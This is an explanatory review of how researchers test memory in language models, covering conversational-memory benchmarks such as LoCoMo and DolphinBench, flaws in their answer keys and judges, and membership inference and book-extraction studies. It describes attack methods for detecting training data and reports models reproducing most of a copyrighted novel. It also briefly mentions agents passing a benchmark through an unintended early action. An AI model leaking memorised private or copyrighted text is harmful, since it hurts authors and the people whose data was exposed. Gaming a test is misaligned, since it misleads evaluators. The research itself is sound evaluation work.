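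Another approach is to give a model two tasks at once, as complex span tasks do with people, and check that the extra text alone doesn't explain any drop in performance. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) did this with Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model had to count while doing a second task, such as tracking the contents of a grid. Adding an equally long passage that required little work made almost no difference to how far the models could count. With a real second task, Gemini's counting capacity fell under every grid it had to track. Claude counted just as well while tracking a grid but got only 66% to 79% of the grid questions right, and its counting capacity fell by 28% when the second task was to apply a rule. Most of these figures come from a single run, though repeats of several conditions gave the same result for the added text. If the figures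 hold up, they suggest that a language model can have a limited working memory in the sense that it can keep track of only so much at once, even while all the text remains in view.

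## LoCoMo and other tests of conversational memory

All the letters of an n-back task fit in a language model's context window, but months of conversation with the same person may not. Developers have therefore given assistants memory systems, which they test mostly by asking questions about long, artificial conversations. Earlier, simpler tests checked whether a model could find one sentence in a long text.

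### Needles in a haystack

In a "needle in a haystack" test, the researcher hides a sentence (the needle) in a long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The researcher then moves the needle and lengthens the text to see where the model starts to miss it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the needle usually has nothing to do with the text around it, which makes it easier to find.

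Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) found in *NoLiMa* that these tests were also easy because the question and the needle often shared words, which a model could search for. Their own test avoids such matches. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. According to The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts*, 10 of the 12 models tested fell to half their short-text performance at 32,000 tokens. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 36.7% with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000.

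A model that never learned where the opera house is will fail however short the text is, so a low score on NoLiMa could reflect missing knowledge. But missing knowledge can't explain why scores fall as the text gets longer, because what the model has learned doesn't change with the length of the text.

### How LoCoMo and LongMemEval work

A memory system writes, stores and retrieves records. When a user mentions a dog called Biscuit, the system writes a short record and stores it with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each new message into numbers too, and retrieves the records with the most similar numbers. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant design. Such a system can fail because it never wrote the fact down, lost or overwrote it, or didn't retrieve it. The model can also ignore a fact that the system retrieved.

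LoCoMo is one of the most widely used tests of conversational memory. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They had language models chat as characters with invented lives and timelines, and people then corrected the conversations, which average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens over up to 32 sessions. The benchmark tests answering questions, summarising events and continuing a conversation with pictures, but developers mostly report scores on the questions. The commonly used version has ten conversations and 1,540 ordinary questions. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) counts another 446 that a system should refuse to answer.

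One LoCoMo question is about when Melanie ran a charity race. In a conversation dated Thursday, 25 May 2023, she said she had run it "last Saturday", so the system must find that remark and work out that the race was on 20 May. This takes some reasoning as well as memory, and other questions take more reasoning. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) objects to LoCoMo questions that are "reasoning tasks presented as memory tasks", including one whose expected answer is "Middle-class or wealthy".

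LoCoMo originally scored answers by how many words they shared with the expected answer. This penalises correct answers that are long or worded differently. In an example from *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026), the expected answer to a question about the number of doctor's appointments was "2". A model replied that there had been two doctors and named both, and its answer scored 7.7 out of 100. Most researchers now have another language model, called a judge, decide whether an answer is right.

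LongMemEval has 500 questions and comes in two sizes, with about 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens of conversation per question. The questions cover single facts, facts spread over several sessions, facts that change, and dates. Some can't be answered from the conversation, and the system should say so. LongMemEval also uses a language model to grade the answers.

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) argues that LoCoMo and LongMemEval cover too little of what memory involves, a fault Messick called construct underrepresentation. The paper's own benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, gives a system long texts piece by piece and tests whether it can find a fact, learn a new task from examples, understand a long text as a whole, and replace outdated information. Replacing outdated information seems especially hard. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer,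 2026) quotes scores of 18% for Mem0 and 7% for Zep, two commercial memory systems, on the simpler questions that test it. But these questions pair a true fact with a later, false replacement that the system is supposed to accept, so a model can also fail by answering with the true fact it learned in training.

### Reading instead of remembering

LoCoMo's conversations fit easily into the context window of any recent model, so a developer can paste in the whole conversation instead of using a memory system. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with using no memory and with four memory systems, including HippoRAG 2, which stores facts as a network, and MilaMem, the researchers' own prototype. Every test used the same language model.

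| | LoCoMo (%) | LongMemEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.71 | 6.80 |
| Conversation pasted into the prompt | 93.83 | 51.00 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.35 | 71.20 |
| MilaMem | 81.62 | 73.20 |
| Mem0 | 81.23 | 71.00 |
| Letta | 74.16 | 54.60 |

The first two rows are controls. Without the history, a model can answer only by guessing or from its weights, and on LoCoMo it gets almost no questions right. LongMemEval's 6.80% probably comes from the questions that reward a model for saying it doesn't know. With the history, the model can answer by reading alone. This scored higher than every memory system on LoCoMo, so a high score on that test doesn't show that a system is good at choosing what to keep.

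*We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026), a blog post whose author has a commercial interest in memory products, makes the same complaint about the smaller LongMemEval, calling it "a context window test, not a memory test" because its 115,000 tokens fit into current windows of 200,000 to a million. But in the table, three of the four memory systems beat reading the full text by about 20 points or more. The post itself quotes a similar result for GPT-4o, which scored 60.20% from the full text and 84.23% with a memory system that condensed it.

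So LongMemEval does measure something that memory systems provide, but part of it may be help with reading. Many models got lost in long texts on NoLiMa, and a model that does so will benefit from anything that shortens them. Goel and colleagues also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered its score on the full text. If memory systems are partly helping with reading, their advantage on this test would shrink with models that read better, even if the memory systems stayed the same.

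Putting the whole conversation in the prompt is a less practical alternative to a memory system when conversations are longer. Goel and colleagues tested conversations of 500,000 and a million tokens from another benchmark, BEAM, and could fit only the most recent part into the prompt. Using that part alone scored about 30%, compared with 44% to 60% for the memory systems.

### Questions that announce a memory test

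Someone who asks "What am I allergic to?" shows the assistant that it needs to search its memory and what to look for. People rarely give such cues in ordinary conversation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Locomo-Plus* that LoCoMo's usual instructions also reveal the type of each question. This raised scores most on questions about dates and questions that a system should refuse to answer.

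They therefore added questions with hidden cues. For example, a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want to avoid distractions. Many turns later, the user asks whether to start a new TV series, without mentioning the exam. The researchers discarded pairs of messages that were too similar in wording or meaning. A judge marks the reply correct if it takes the earlier remark into account.

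Between the original questions and the new ones, GPT-4o's score fell from 63.0% to 21.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 71.8% to 26.1%, and Mem0's from 57.2% to 15.8%. GPT-4o and Gemini had the whole conversation in the prompt, so they can't have failed because a memory system lost the remark. Apparently they either didn't connect it with the new question, or connected it but didn't mention it. A person who remembered a friend's exam might also just say that the series is good, and this test would count that as a memory failure.

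Mem0's 57.2% on the original questions is also 24 points below its LoCoMo score in Goel and colleagues' table. The two studies used different models and judges, and only the lower score includes the questions that a system should refuse to answer. A LoCoMo score therefore means little unless the reader knows which model, judge and questions were used.

### Wrong answer keys and unreliable judges

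LoCoMo's answer key dates Melanie's race to the Sunday before 25 May, but she said it was on a Saturday. Li, Guo and colleagues noticed the error when a model gave the right day. Two people marked the answer wrong because they trusted the key, while the automatic judge checked the conversation and marked it right.

The audit by penfieldlabs found 99 such errors among the 1,540 ordinary questions, or 6.4%. In one, the answer key requires "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation contains only the words "this beauty" and a picture of a red sports car. The car's name comes from a search term that someone used to find the picture, and no memory system receives that term. Another 24 questions attribute a remark to the wrong speaker.

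Because the author has a commercial interest, these findings need support from other sources, and the error rate has some. For *LazyMem* (2026), three experts checked a sample of 314 LoCoMo questions and found 19 with wrong answers, or 6.1%. Spencer, who also publishes his own memory software, says an open report on the benchmark's website also describes the problem.

If 6.4% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect system should score at most about 93.6% with a strict judge. But in Goel and colleagues' study, a model given the whole conversation scored 93.83%. Their judge also saw the supporting evidence, so it may have accepted right answers that the key contradicts, or it may have been too lenient. Either way, a better system could score only slightly higher.

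The audit also found that the usual judge, GPT-4o mini, often accepts wrong answers. The author generated a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for every question, and the judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of the vague answers that contained none of the required details.

The judge was largely following its instructions. A widely used prompt, reproduced in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026), tells the judge to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". *Cognis* (2026) traces this wording to Mem0's evaluation method.

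Such a judge helps weak systems most. Suppose one system gets 80% of the questions right and another 60%, and all their wrong answers are vague in this way. If the judge accepts 63% of those wrong answers, the scores will be about 93% and 85%, so a 20-point difference shrinks to about 7.

Real systems may seldom give such answers, though, and checks of judges on real answers are more reassuring.

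| Study | What people or fixed rules found |
|---|---|
| *LazyMem* | On LoCoMo, the judge was wrong about 7.8% of answers, and 293 of its 294 mistakes were rejections of right answers |
| *MemLens* (2026) | The judge accepted wrong answers on 5.4% of the items and rejected right ones on 1.0% |
| *EvalMem* (2026) | A newer judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with people on 96.7% of answers |

The judge in the first study was too strict and the one in the second too lenient, so readers can't apply a standard correction to published scores. In *MemLens*, the errors didn't change the order of the best systems. *Where to Look and What to Use* had four judges mark the same answers from five systems. The top three systems stayed in the same order, but the order of the last two depended on the judge.

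The 63% shows that a system could score well on LoCoMo by finding the right conversation and saying something vague about it. It doesn't mean that most accepted answers are wrong. It also isn't a margin of error, although the post treats it as one when it says that score differences smaller than 63% can't be interpreted.

### Acting on what a system remembers

A correct answer to a question about the past may not show that an assistant can use the information later. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents, which are models that act by using software tools, can do this. Each of its 701 tasks has several sessions, and what the agent does in one affects the next.

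In the shopping tasks, an agent might buy a 75-inch television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in a later one. The travel tasks start with one person's itinerary, and five to eight others then join the trip with requests such as having dinner with Rebecca on the second day. In the mathematics and physics tasks, the agent must prove the results that lead up to a research paper's main claim and then reuse those results. The web-search tasks add one condition at a time.

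The table gives the share of tasks completed by one small OpenAI model with different kinds of memory.

| | Shopping (%) | Travel (%) | Web search (%) | Mathematics (%) | Physics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 |
| Keyword search of the history | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 |
| Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 |

He et al. conclude that agents with nearly perfect scores on tests like LoCoMo do poorly when they must act on what they remember. Mem0, for instance, completed an average of only 13% of their tasks, though it had scored 81% on LoCoMo in a study by Goel et al. that ran it with a different model.

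It is less clear that memory was the problem. A travel plan has 30 slots, most of them with conditions, and the agent completed none of the travel tasks even when given the whole history. Every method scored zero, so the scores don't show which has the better memory. *Harness the Memory* (2026) had the same difficulty with another small model. Even with partial credit, every method scored between 2.6% and 4.0% on the travel tasks.

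The web-search results are more informative. The web-search tasks have the longest histories, at about 122,000 tokens, and both memory systems and the keyword search did much better on them than the full history. Memory systems seem to help when there is too much to read, as they did on LongMemEval. The full history did best in physics, but with only 20 tasks, the gap between 50% and 25% is five tasks.

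MemoryArena lacks a control that measures how often the agent succeeds when given only the facts it needs. With that control, researchers could tell whether an agent failed because it didn't remember the television or because it couldn't do the shopping task.

### Tasks that succeed only with the history

*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) builds that control into its task selection. The benchmark has three fictional users (a chief executive, an engineer and a product manager), each with about 500,000 tokens of messages spanning several simulated years. An agent works through one user's messages and then does 200 tasks for that user.

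In one task, the chief executive, Morgan, writes that she is out early and wants a small latte for pickup. She doesn't name a café, but months earlier she had mentioned "still doing blue bottle if i'm out early enough". The agent passes if it orders from Blue Bottle.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna try each task four times, twice with the earlier messages it needed and twice without them. They accepted the task only if the model succeeded both times with the messages and failed both times without them. They also read the records of the attempts to make sure that the failures came from missing information, not from broken tools.

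The successes show that the task is possible and that the stated facts are sufficient. Requiring them would rule out a question like the one about the Ferrari, which no system can answer from the conversation. The two failures are only weak evidence that the model can't easily do the task without the history. If Morgan's phone listed four cafés and the agent chose at random, it would miss Blue Bottle both times 56% of the time (0.75²), and the task would be accepted even though a guess succeeds one time in four. Running every tested agent without memory and publishing its score would show how often agents can still succeed by guessing.

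| Agent | Built-in memory (%) | Mem0 (%) | Honcho (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes with GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.67 | 70.67 | 68.50 |
| Hermes with MiniMax M3 | 26.50 | 47.83 | 47.33 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.33 | 32.33 | 35.83 |

Mem0, the company that employs Rathi and colleagues, had the highest score. With the same agent, a rival system called Hindsight scored 69.50%, only seven tasks fewer out of 600, and Honcho did better than Mem0 with Claude Code. Mem0's score ranged from 32% to 71% depending on the agent, so each score reflects the combination of a model, its software and a memory system.

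The selection also favours GPT-5.6 Luna, because it had already completed every task twice when given the relevant messages, while MiniMax M3 and Claude Sonnet 5 had not. Some of their failures may be unrelated to memory, and giving them the same messages would show how many.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) uses a similar control for tasks such as issuing a refund that a customer agreed to in an earlier session. A program checks that the amount appears nowhere in the later session, and agents without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on it. In an early version, some agents issued the refund in the earlier session, as soon as they were given the amount, and so passed the later test without remembering anything. The researchers now count a task only if the agent completes it during the later session.

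### Conversations written from known facts

The errors in LoCoMo's answer key arose partly because its makers wrote the conversations first and extracted the answers afterwards. Spencer reverses the order. A program first generates a fictional user's life as a list of facts, each with the dates between which it is true. A language model then writes chats and emails that contain these facts, and a check confirms that each fact is there. The program generates the questions and answers from the list. Because the people are invented, a model can't get the answers from its training data.

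The dates matter because facts change. If a user moves house in week five, the program can identify the correct address for week three and for week nine without anyone reading the messages.

Because the researcher knows every fact in advance, they can also check what a memory system wrote down before asking it any questions. In Spencer's test, systems failed 24% of questions about facts they had recorded badly and 2% of questions about facts they had recorded cleanly. Bad records may not be the only cause of this difference, because facts that are hard to record may also be hard to use.

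Spencer also found that the best memory system depended on how long the history was. After three weeks of messages, a system that kept a short, carefully edited summary scored highest among the memory systems, at 94.2%. By nine weeks it had dropped many early facts to save space, and its score on questions about them had fallen from 96% to 72%. By then, a system that kept everything as a network of facts did at least as well for all six simulated users. Reading the full history matched or beat every memory system at three weeks.

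Six users is a small sample. When a second judge marked the answers, the network system gained on the summary for all six. If there were no real difference, all six would change in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). With the first judge, only five of the six did. The result is still a good reason not to choose a memory system for years of use based on a three-week test.

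### Scoring retrieval separately from use

A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. InMind, the benchmark in *Keep It InMind*, separates the steps by testing the same fact in several ways. In one of its 125 tasks, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy, and 38 more sessions of conversation follow. The researchers then ask what the user is allergic to, which tests whether the system stored the fact. They also ask for a macaron recipe, and a good answer has to mention the allergy because macarons contain almond flour.

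For the recipe request, one judge, who doesn't see the model's answer, checks whether the records the system retrieved included the allergy. Another judge checks whether the answer took the allergy into account. As a control, the researchers put the allergy directly into the prompt to see whether the model knows enough about macarons to connect them to it.

| | Recalls the fact when asked (%) | Retrieves it for the indirect request (%) | Takes it into account (%) |
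|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| MemoryOS | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Mem0 | 76.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Fact placed in the prompt | – | 100.0 | 84.0 |

A-Mem had stored every fact, and the model could usually connect a fact to the request when it was given that fact, so the failures came mostly from retrieval. The system searches for records that resemble the request, and a note about nuts doesn't resemble a request for macarons. Only the model can connect the two, and it gets the note only if the search has already found it.

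Li, Du and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the search. They had a model keep a user profile of at most 200 lines, which the assistant received with every request. The assistant then took the fact into account in 68.8% of the tasks. The profile differed from the memory systems in other ways, but the improvement was large enough that a missing cue is the most likely cause of their lower scores.

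The tasks exaggerate how often this would happen in practice. The researchers began with 1,000 candidates and discarded 700 because the fact resembled the request, and memory systems handle such cases well. An assistant could also score well by always giving warnings, since InMind doesn't penalise unnecessary ones.

InMind would also benefit from a control run without the history, like DolphinBench's. In one run of HippoRAG 2 with a weaker search, the model received the needed fact in only 1 of the 125 tasks, but 11 answers passed, so at least ten of those can't have depended on the memory. For example, a model may warn that lilies are poisonous to cats whether or not it knows that the user has a cat.

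An agent can also retrieve a fact and fail to act on it. Better retrieval wouldn't fix this, though it would help with the macarons. In Mishra and Mishra's hardest tasks, a value such as a delivery address changes between sessions. One system retrieved the latest value in 55 cases, sometimes along with the old one, and the agent acted on it in only 30 of those cases. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the program that counted these cases missed some reformatted values.

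### Whether the route to the answer matters

Many users would say they only want the right answer. If a model scores 94% with the whole conversation pasted in, they care little whether it remembered the conversation or read it. Goel and colleagues similarly define a memory system's performance as how much it improves the agent's success at its tasks. This approach would be acceptable under the *Standards* for a claim only about right answers.

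But the method used to answer a question affects what users pay. In Goel and colleagues' test, the agent processed about 98,000 tokens per LoCoMo question when the conversation was in the prompt, and 1,200 to 9,500 when it used a memory system. Mishra and Mishra found that the best memory system in each area gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much improvement per dollar as rereading everything. DolphinBench therefore requires developers to report cost and waiting time along with accuracy.

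The defence also applies only to the kind of question and length of history in the test. A buyer who wants an assistant that will work for several years, or one that remembers an allergy without being asked, can't infer from the LoCoMo score that it will do so. Trying the assistant out may not reveal a problem, because people naturally check its memory by asking direct questions.

Users may also want an assistant to forget. Goel and colleagues tested this by asking about a fact before and after the user requested its deletion. They counted a success only if the assistant answered correctly before the request and no longer revealed the fact afterwards. MilaMem succeeded with 47% of the requests and Letta with 19%. Mem0 and HippoRAG 2 never succeeded, partly because the researchers' software gave them no way to act on a deletion request in ordinary language.

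## Tests of whether a model has memorised a text

Researchers can't look up a sentence in a language model's weights as they can in a memory system's records. To find out whether a particular text was in the training data, they use membership inference, which usually means measuring how well the model predicts the text. They call these methods attacks because their original purpose was to show that a model leaks private data.

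Psychologists use a similar test on people, called a recognition test. Someone studies a list of words and later has to pick them out from a mix of old and new words. The new words must resemble the old ones in every other respect. If all the old words were animals and all the new ones were tools, someone who knew only that the list was about animals could get full marks, even without having seen it. In many early tests of membership inference, the texts from the training data similarly differed in other ways from the texts they were compared with.

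### How the attacks work

A language model gives a probability to each token, based on the text before it. The simplest test averages the logarithms of these probabilities and guesses that the text was in the training data if the average is high enough. But a plain sentence about the weather gets a high average even if it wasn't in the training data, and a list of serial numbers may get a low one even if it was. Other tests therefore adjust for how hard the text is to predict. One subtracts a second model's result for the same text, and another divides by the text's size after compression with an ordinary program.

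Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots hits against false alarms as the cut-off for calling a text old moves from strict to lenient. Like d′, the AUC doesn't depend on the choice of a particular cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen old text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen new one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives .5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

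### New texts from a later date

Most companies don't publish their training data, so early test sets used dates to separate texts a model may have read from texts it couldn't have. WikiMIA, from 2023, used Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as old texts and pages from 2023 onwards as new ones. A model trained between those dates can't have read the new pages, but the two sets also describe different years, so a test could tell them apart by their content without detecting memorisation. The invented texts below illustrate this problem.

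| Old text | Latest year mentioned | New text | Latest year mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge opening | 2009 | An election | 2023 |
| A football final | 2012 | A storm | 2024 |
| A museum fire | 2014 | A film festival | 2023 |
| A rail strike | 2016 | A painter's life | 1998 |

Suppose an attack ignores the model and treats earlier years as a sign of an old text. There are 16 ways to pair an old text with a new one, and the old text has the earlier year in all but the four with the painter, so the AUC is 12/16, or .75. That looks like a fairly successful test of memory, even though the attack didn't use the model.

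Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured the effect with the Pythia models. These models were trained on the Pile, a public collection whose makers kept some texts out of the training data. When the training texts and the unseen texts both came from the Pile, none of five attacks reached an AUC of .6 on anything except computer code. On Wikipedia articles, the best attack on the largest model scored .579. The same attack on the same model scored .796 after Duan and colleagues replaced only the unseen articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards. The model had not changed, so the rise must have come from the choice of unseen articles.

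Choosing texts by their wording, as well as by their dates, can create such a difference. When Duan and colleagues chose new medical papers that shared few short phrases with the training data, one attack's AUC rose from .512 to .792.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested simple classifiers that used only the texts, not the model. These classifiers beat the best published attacks on all eight test sets.

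| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Hits at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | .880 | .914 |
| Gutenberg books | Hits at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers from adjacent months | Hits at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, a rule that only looked for dates had a hit rate of 52.3%, higher than the best attack's. The 94.7% came from a classifier that used most of the texts to learn which words were typical of each set, then sorted the rest. The difference in the last row is tiny. Although the makers of that set had tried hard to avoid the problem, papers from the later month were about 25 times as likely to contain certain terms, including "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month.

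Nobody could tell from these test sets whether an attack detects memory or dates, though these results don't prove that the published attacks worked by detecting dates. Running the test without the model is the same kind of control as asking LoCoMo's questions without the conversation.

### Properly matched texts

Developers shuffle their training texts, and a few publish the order. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used versions of the Pythia models saved partway through training, and compared texts the models had already been trained on with texts that came later in the order. Because of the shuffling, only chance decided which group a text fell into. Classifiers that did not use the model scored between .490 and .505, close to the .5 expected from guessing. Six attacks that used the model to judge whether it had been trained on a text did no better, scoring between .487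 and .513 across five model sizes.

Matching texts after training is harder. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the test sets Duan's team released exclude new texts that overlap with the training data, so the new texts that remain are unusual. They cite a word-counting classifier that scored up to 0.86 on some of these sets.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had more success with the OLMo 2 models in *OLMo-Detect*. They matched old and new texts for wording and, where they could, for date and quality, until a classifier with no access to the model scored .50, which is chance. The best of 18 attacks had an average AUC of .68. Curated mathematics problems, such as those in GSM8K, were much easier to detect than other texts, so membership inference may be more useful for finding contaminated benchmarks than for checking ordinary web pages. When the researchers deliberately mismatched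 the texts, some AUCs changed by as much as .42.

*Hubble* (2025) planned the comparison before training. It inserted chosen passages into the training data a random number of times, including zero, and used the passages left out as the new items.

### Stronger attacks with reference models

An attack may score .5 because it is weak, even if the model has memorised the text. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a stronger one, the likelihood ratio attack. The researcher trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection, so any given text is in the training data of about half of them. The researcher then measures how well each reference model predicts the text, and checks whether the model under test behaves more like those trained on it or those that weren't. Because the models are compared on the same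 text, it no longer matters whether that text is easy or hard to predict.

Training reference models takes a lot of computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each attack. On models trained for a single pass over their data, which is common for large models, the AUC ranged from .547 to .699. When one model was trained on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from .573 after the first pass to .797 after the last. A single pass therefore leaves some evidence that a text was in the training data, but the evidence is usually weak.

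An average can also hide a few texts that the attack identifies with near certainty. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the hit rate at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%. Even with a low false-alarm rate, most of the texts an attack flags can be false alarms if few of the texts tested were in the training data. Suppose an attack has a 50% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and 100 of 10,000 texts were in the training data. It will correctly flag 50 texts and wrongly flag 99, so about two-thirds of its flags will be false. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a large loss of precision of this kind in models trained to avoid overfitting.

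Membership inference attacks try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that these attacks could work when faint evidence from many documents was combined. But combining documents also adds up any difference in date or style between the old and new ones, which can be mistaken for evidence of training.

For a commercial model, outsiders can't train suitable reference models, because they don't know what else was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that without such reference models, nobody can tell how often an attack would falsely accuse a developer. Comparing a published book with an unpublished draft doesn't solve this. Even if J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo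 Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter", a model not trained on the books would assign a higher probability to the version with "Harry Potter", because its training data includes reviews and encyclopedia pages about him.

The proposed solution is to plant something random in the text. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article, where no reader would notice or repeat it. If the model wasn't trained on the article, the planted number is no more likely than any other to rank as predictable. The chance that it ranks among the *k* most predictable of *N* possible numbers is at most *k*/*N*, so it would land in the top 1% by luck at most 1% of the time. The unused numbers are ideal new items for comparison, because any of them could have been planted instead.

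### Extracting books

Extraction tests recall instead of recognition, because the model has to produce the text itself. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. That threshold is demanding, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90% would reach only about 0.5%.

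Most models had memorised little of most books, but the passages that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", with a program supplying the chapter headings. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for two commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the same book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%.

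Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on books published after Llama's training ended. In one of these, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of appearing, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The long passages that the models did reproduce must therefore be in their weights in some form, because luck can't explain them, just as it can't explain Qwen's exact completions of MATH-500 problems.

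A model that can complete a passage from a book needn't have learned it from that book. Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data didn't include whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were quotations that appear widely online, including verses from the King James Bible.

Failure to extract a text is much weaker evidence than success, because a different prompt might work. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Requiring an exact match also misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that one model could reproduce 1.42% of Wikipedia passages exactly, and 2.57% when small differences were allowed.

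A test may detect that a model was trained on a text even when the text can't be extracted, much as people can often recognise a poem they can't recite. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack most confidently identified as training data, of which 713 were. They couldn't extract any of the 713 in practice, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

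### What counts as memorised

The model could not reproduce those 713 texts, but having read at least some of them changed its behaviour. It had memorised those only if such a change counts as memorising.

It can be unclear whether a model has read a text, because it may complete a passage word for word without having trained on an exact copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) took passages that a model could complete, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of the passages. Some of these remained in the data as near-copies or shorter fragments, and others followed a simple pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

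Membership attacks can also make the opposite mistake and miss near-copies of texts the model was trained on. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each training text with a random one. The attacks were then less likely to classify the altered texts as training data than they were to classify texts the model had never seen that way. Someone worried about a leaked business plan would still want to detect a copy with one word changed.

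Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object to defining memorisation by what a model can produce. A model may answer "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" correctly because the answer was in its training data or because it can multiply. They therefore measure how much the model helps to compress a text, beyond what general knowledge of the language would allow. A text to which a model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so

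bits memorised = bits needed with a reference model − bits needed with the better of the two models

Suppose the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ and the model under test gives it 2⁻²⁰. The model under test has then memorised 150 − 20 = 130 bits of the passage. If both models can work out 2¹⁰⁰, the difference is close to zero, even if one of them has seen the answer. The result depends on the reference model. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used one trained on a larger collection that included the same texts, so anything both models had memorised would wrongly count as general knowledge.

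One study trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise them. As the number of strings grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. This figure depends on the method, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight when models had to memorise random labels.

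Even the higher figure is small compared with the training data. A model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, as one version of Llama 3 did, it would have room for one bit per 520 tokens. Morris and colleagues predict from this kind of ratio that attacks based on predictability will do no better than chance on the average text in most modern models. The average is a poor guide to any particular text, though. Llama 3.1 70B memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book but less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although both were in its training data.

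## Whether memory and reasoning scores reflect separate abilities

Distinguishing memory from reasoning makes sense only if they are different abilities. People who remember a lot tend to reason well too, and the same may be true of AI models, so tests of the two might be measuring a single ability. Psychologists study this question with factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among scores on many tests.

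### Finding factors in a correlation table

Suppose several hundred people take two memory tests (recalling a word list and retelling a story) and two reasoning tests (matrix puzzles and number series). Here are some invented correlations between their scores.

| | Word list | Story | Matrix puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | .48 | | |
| Matrix puzzles | .36 | .27 | |
| Number series | .28 | .21 | .63 |

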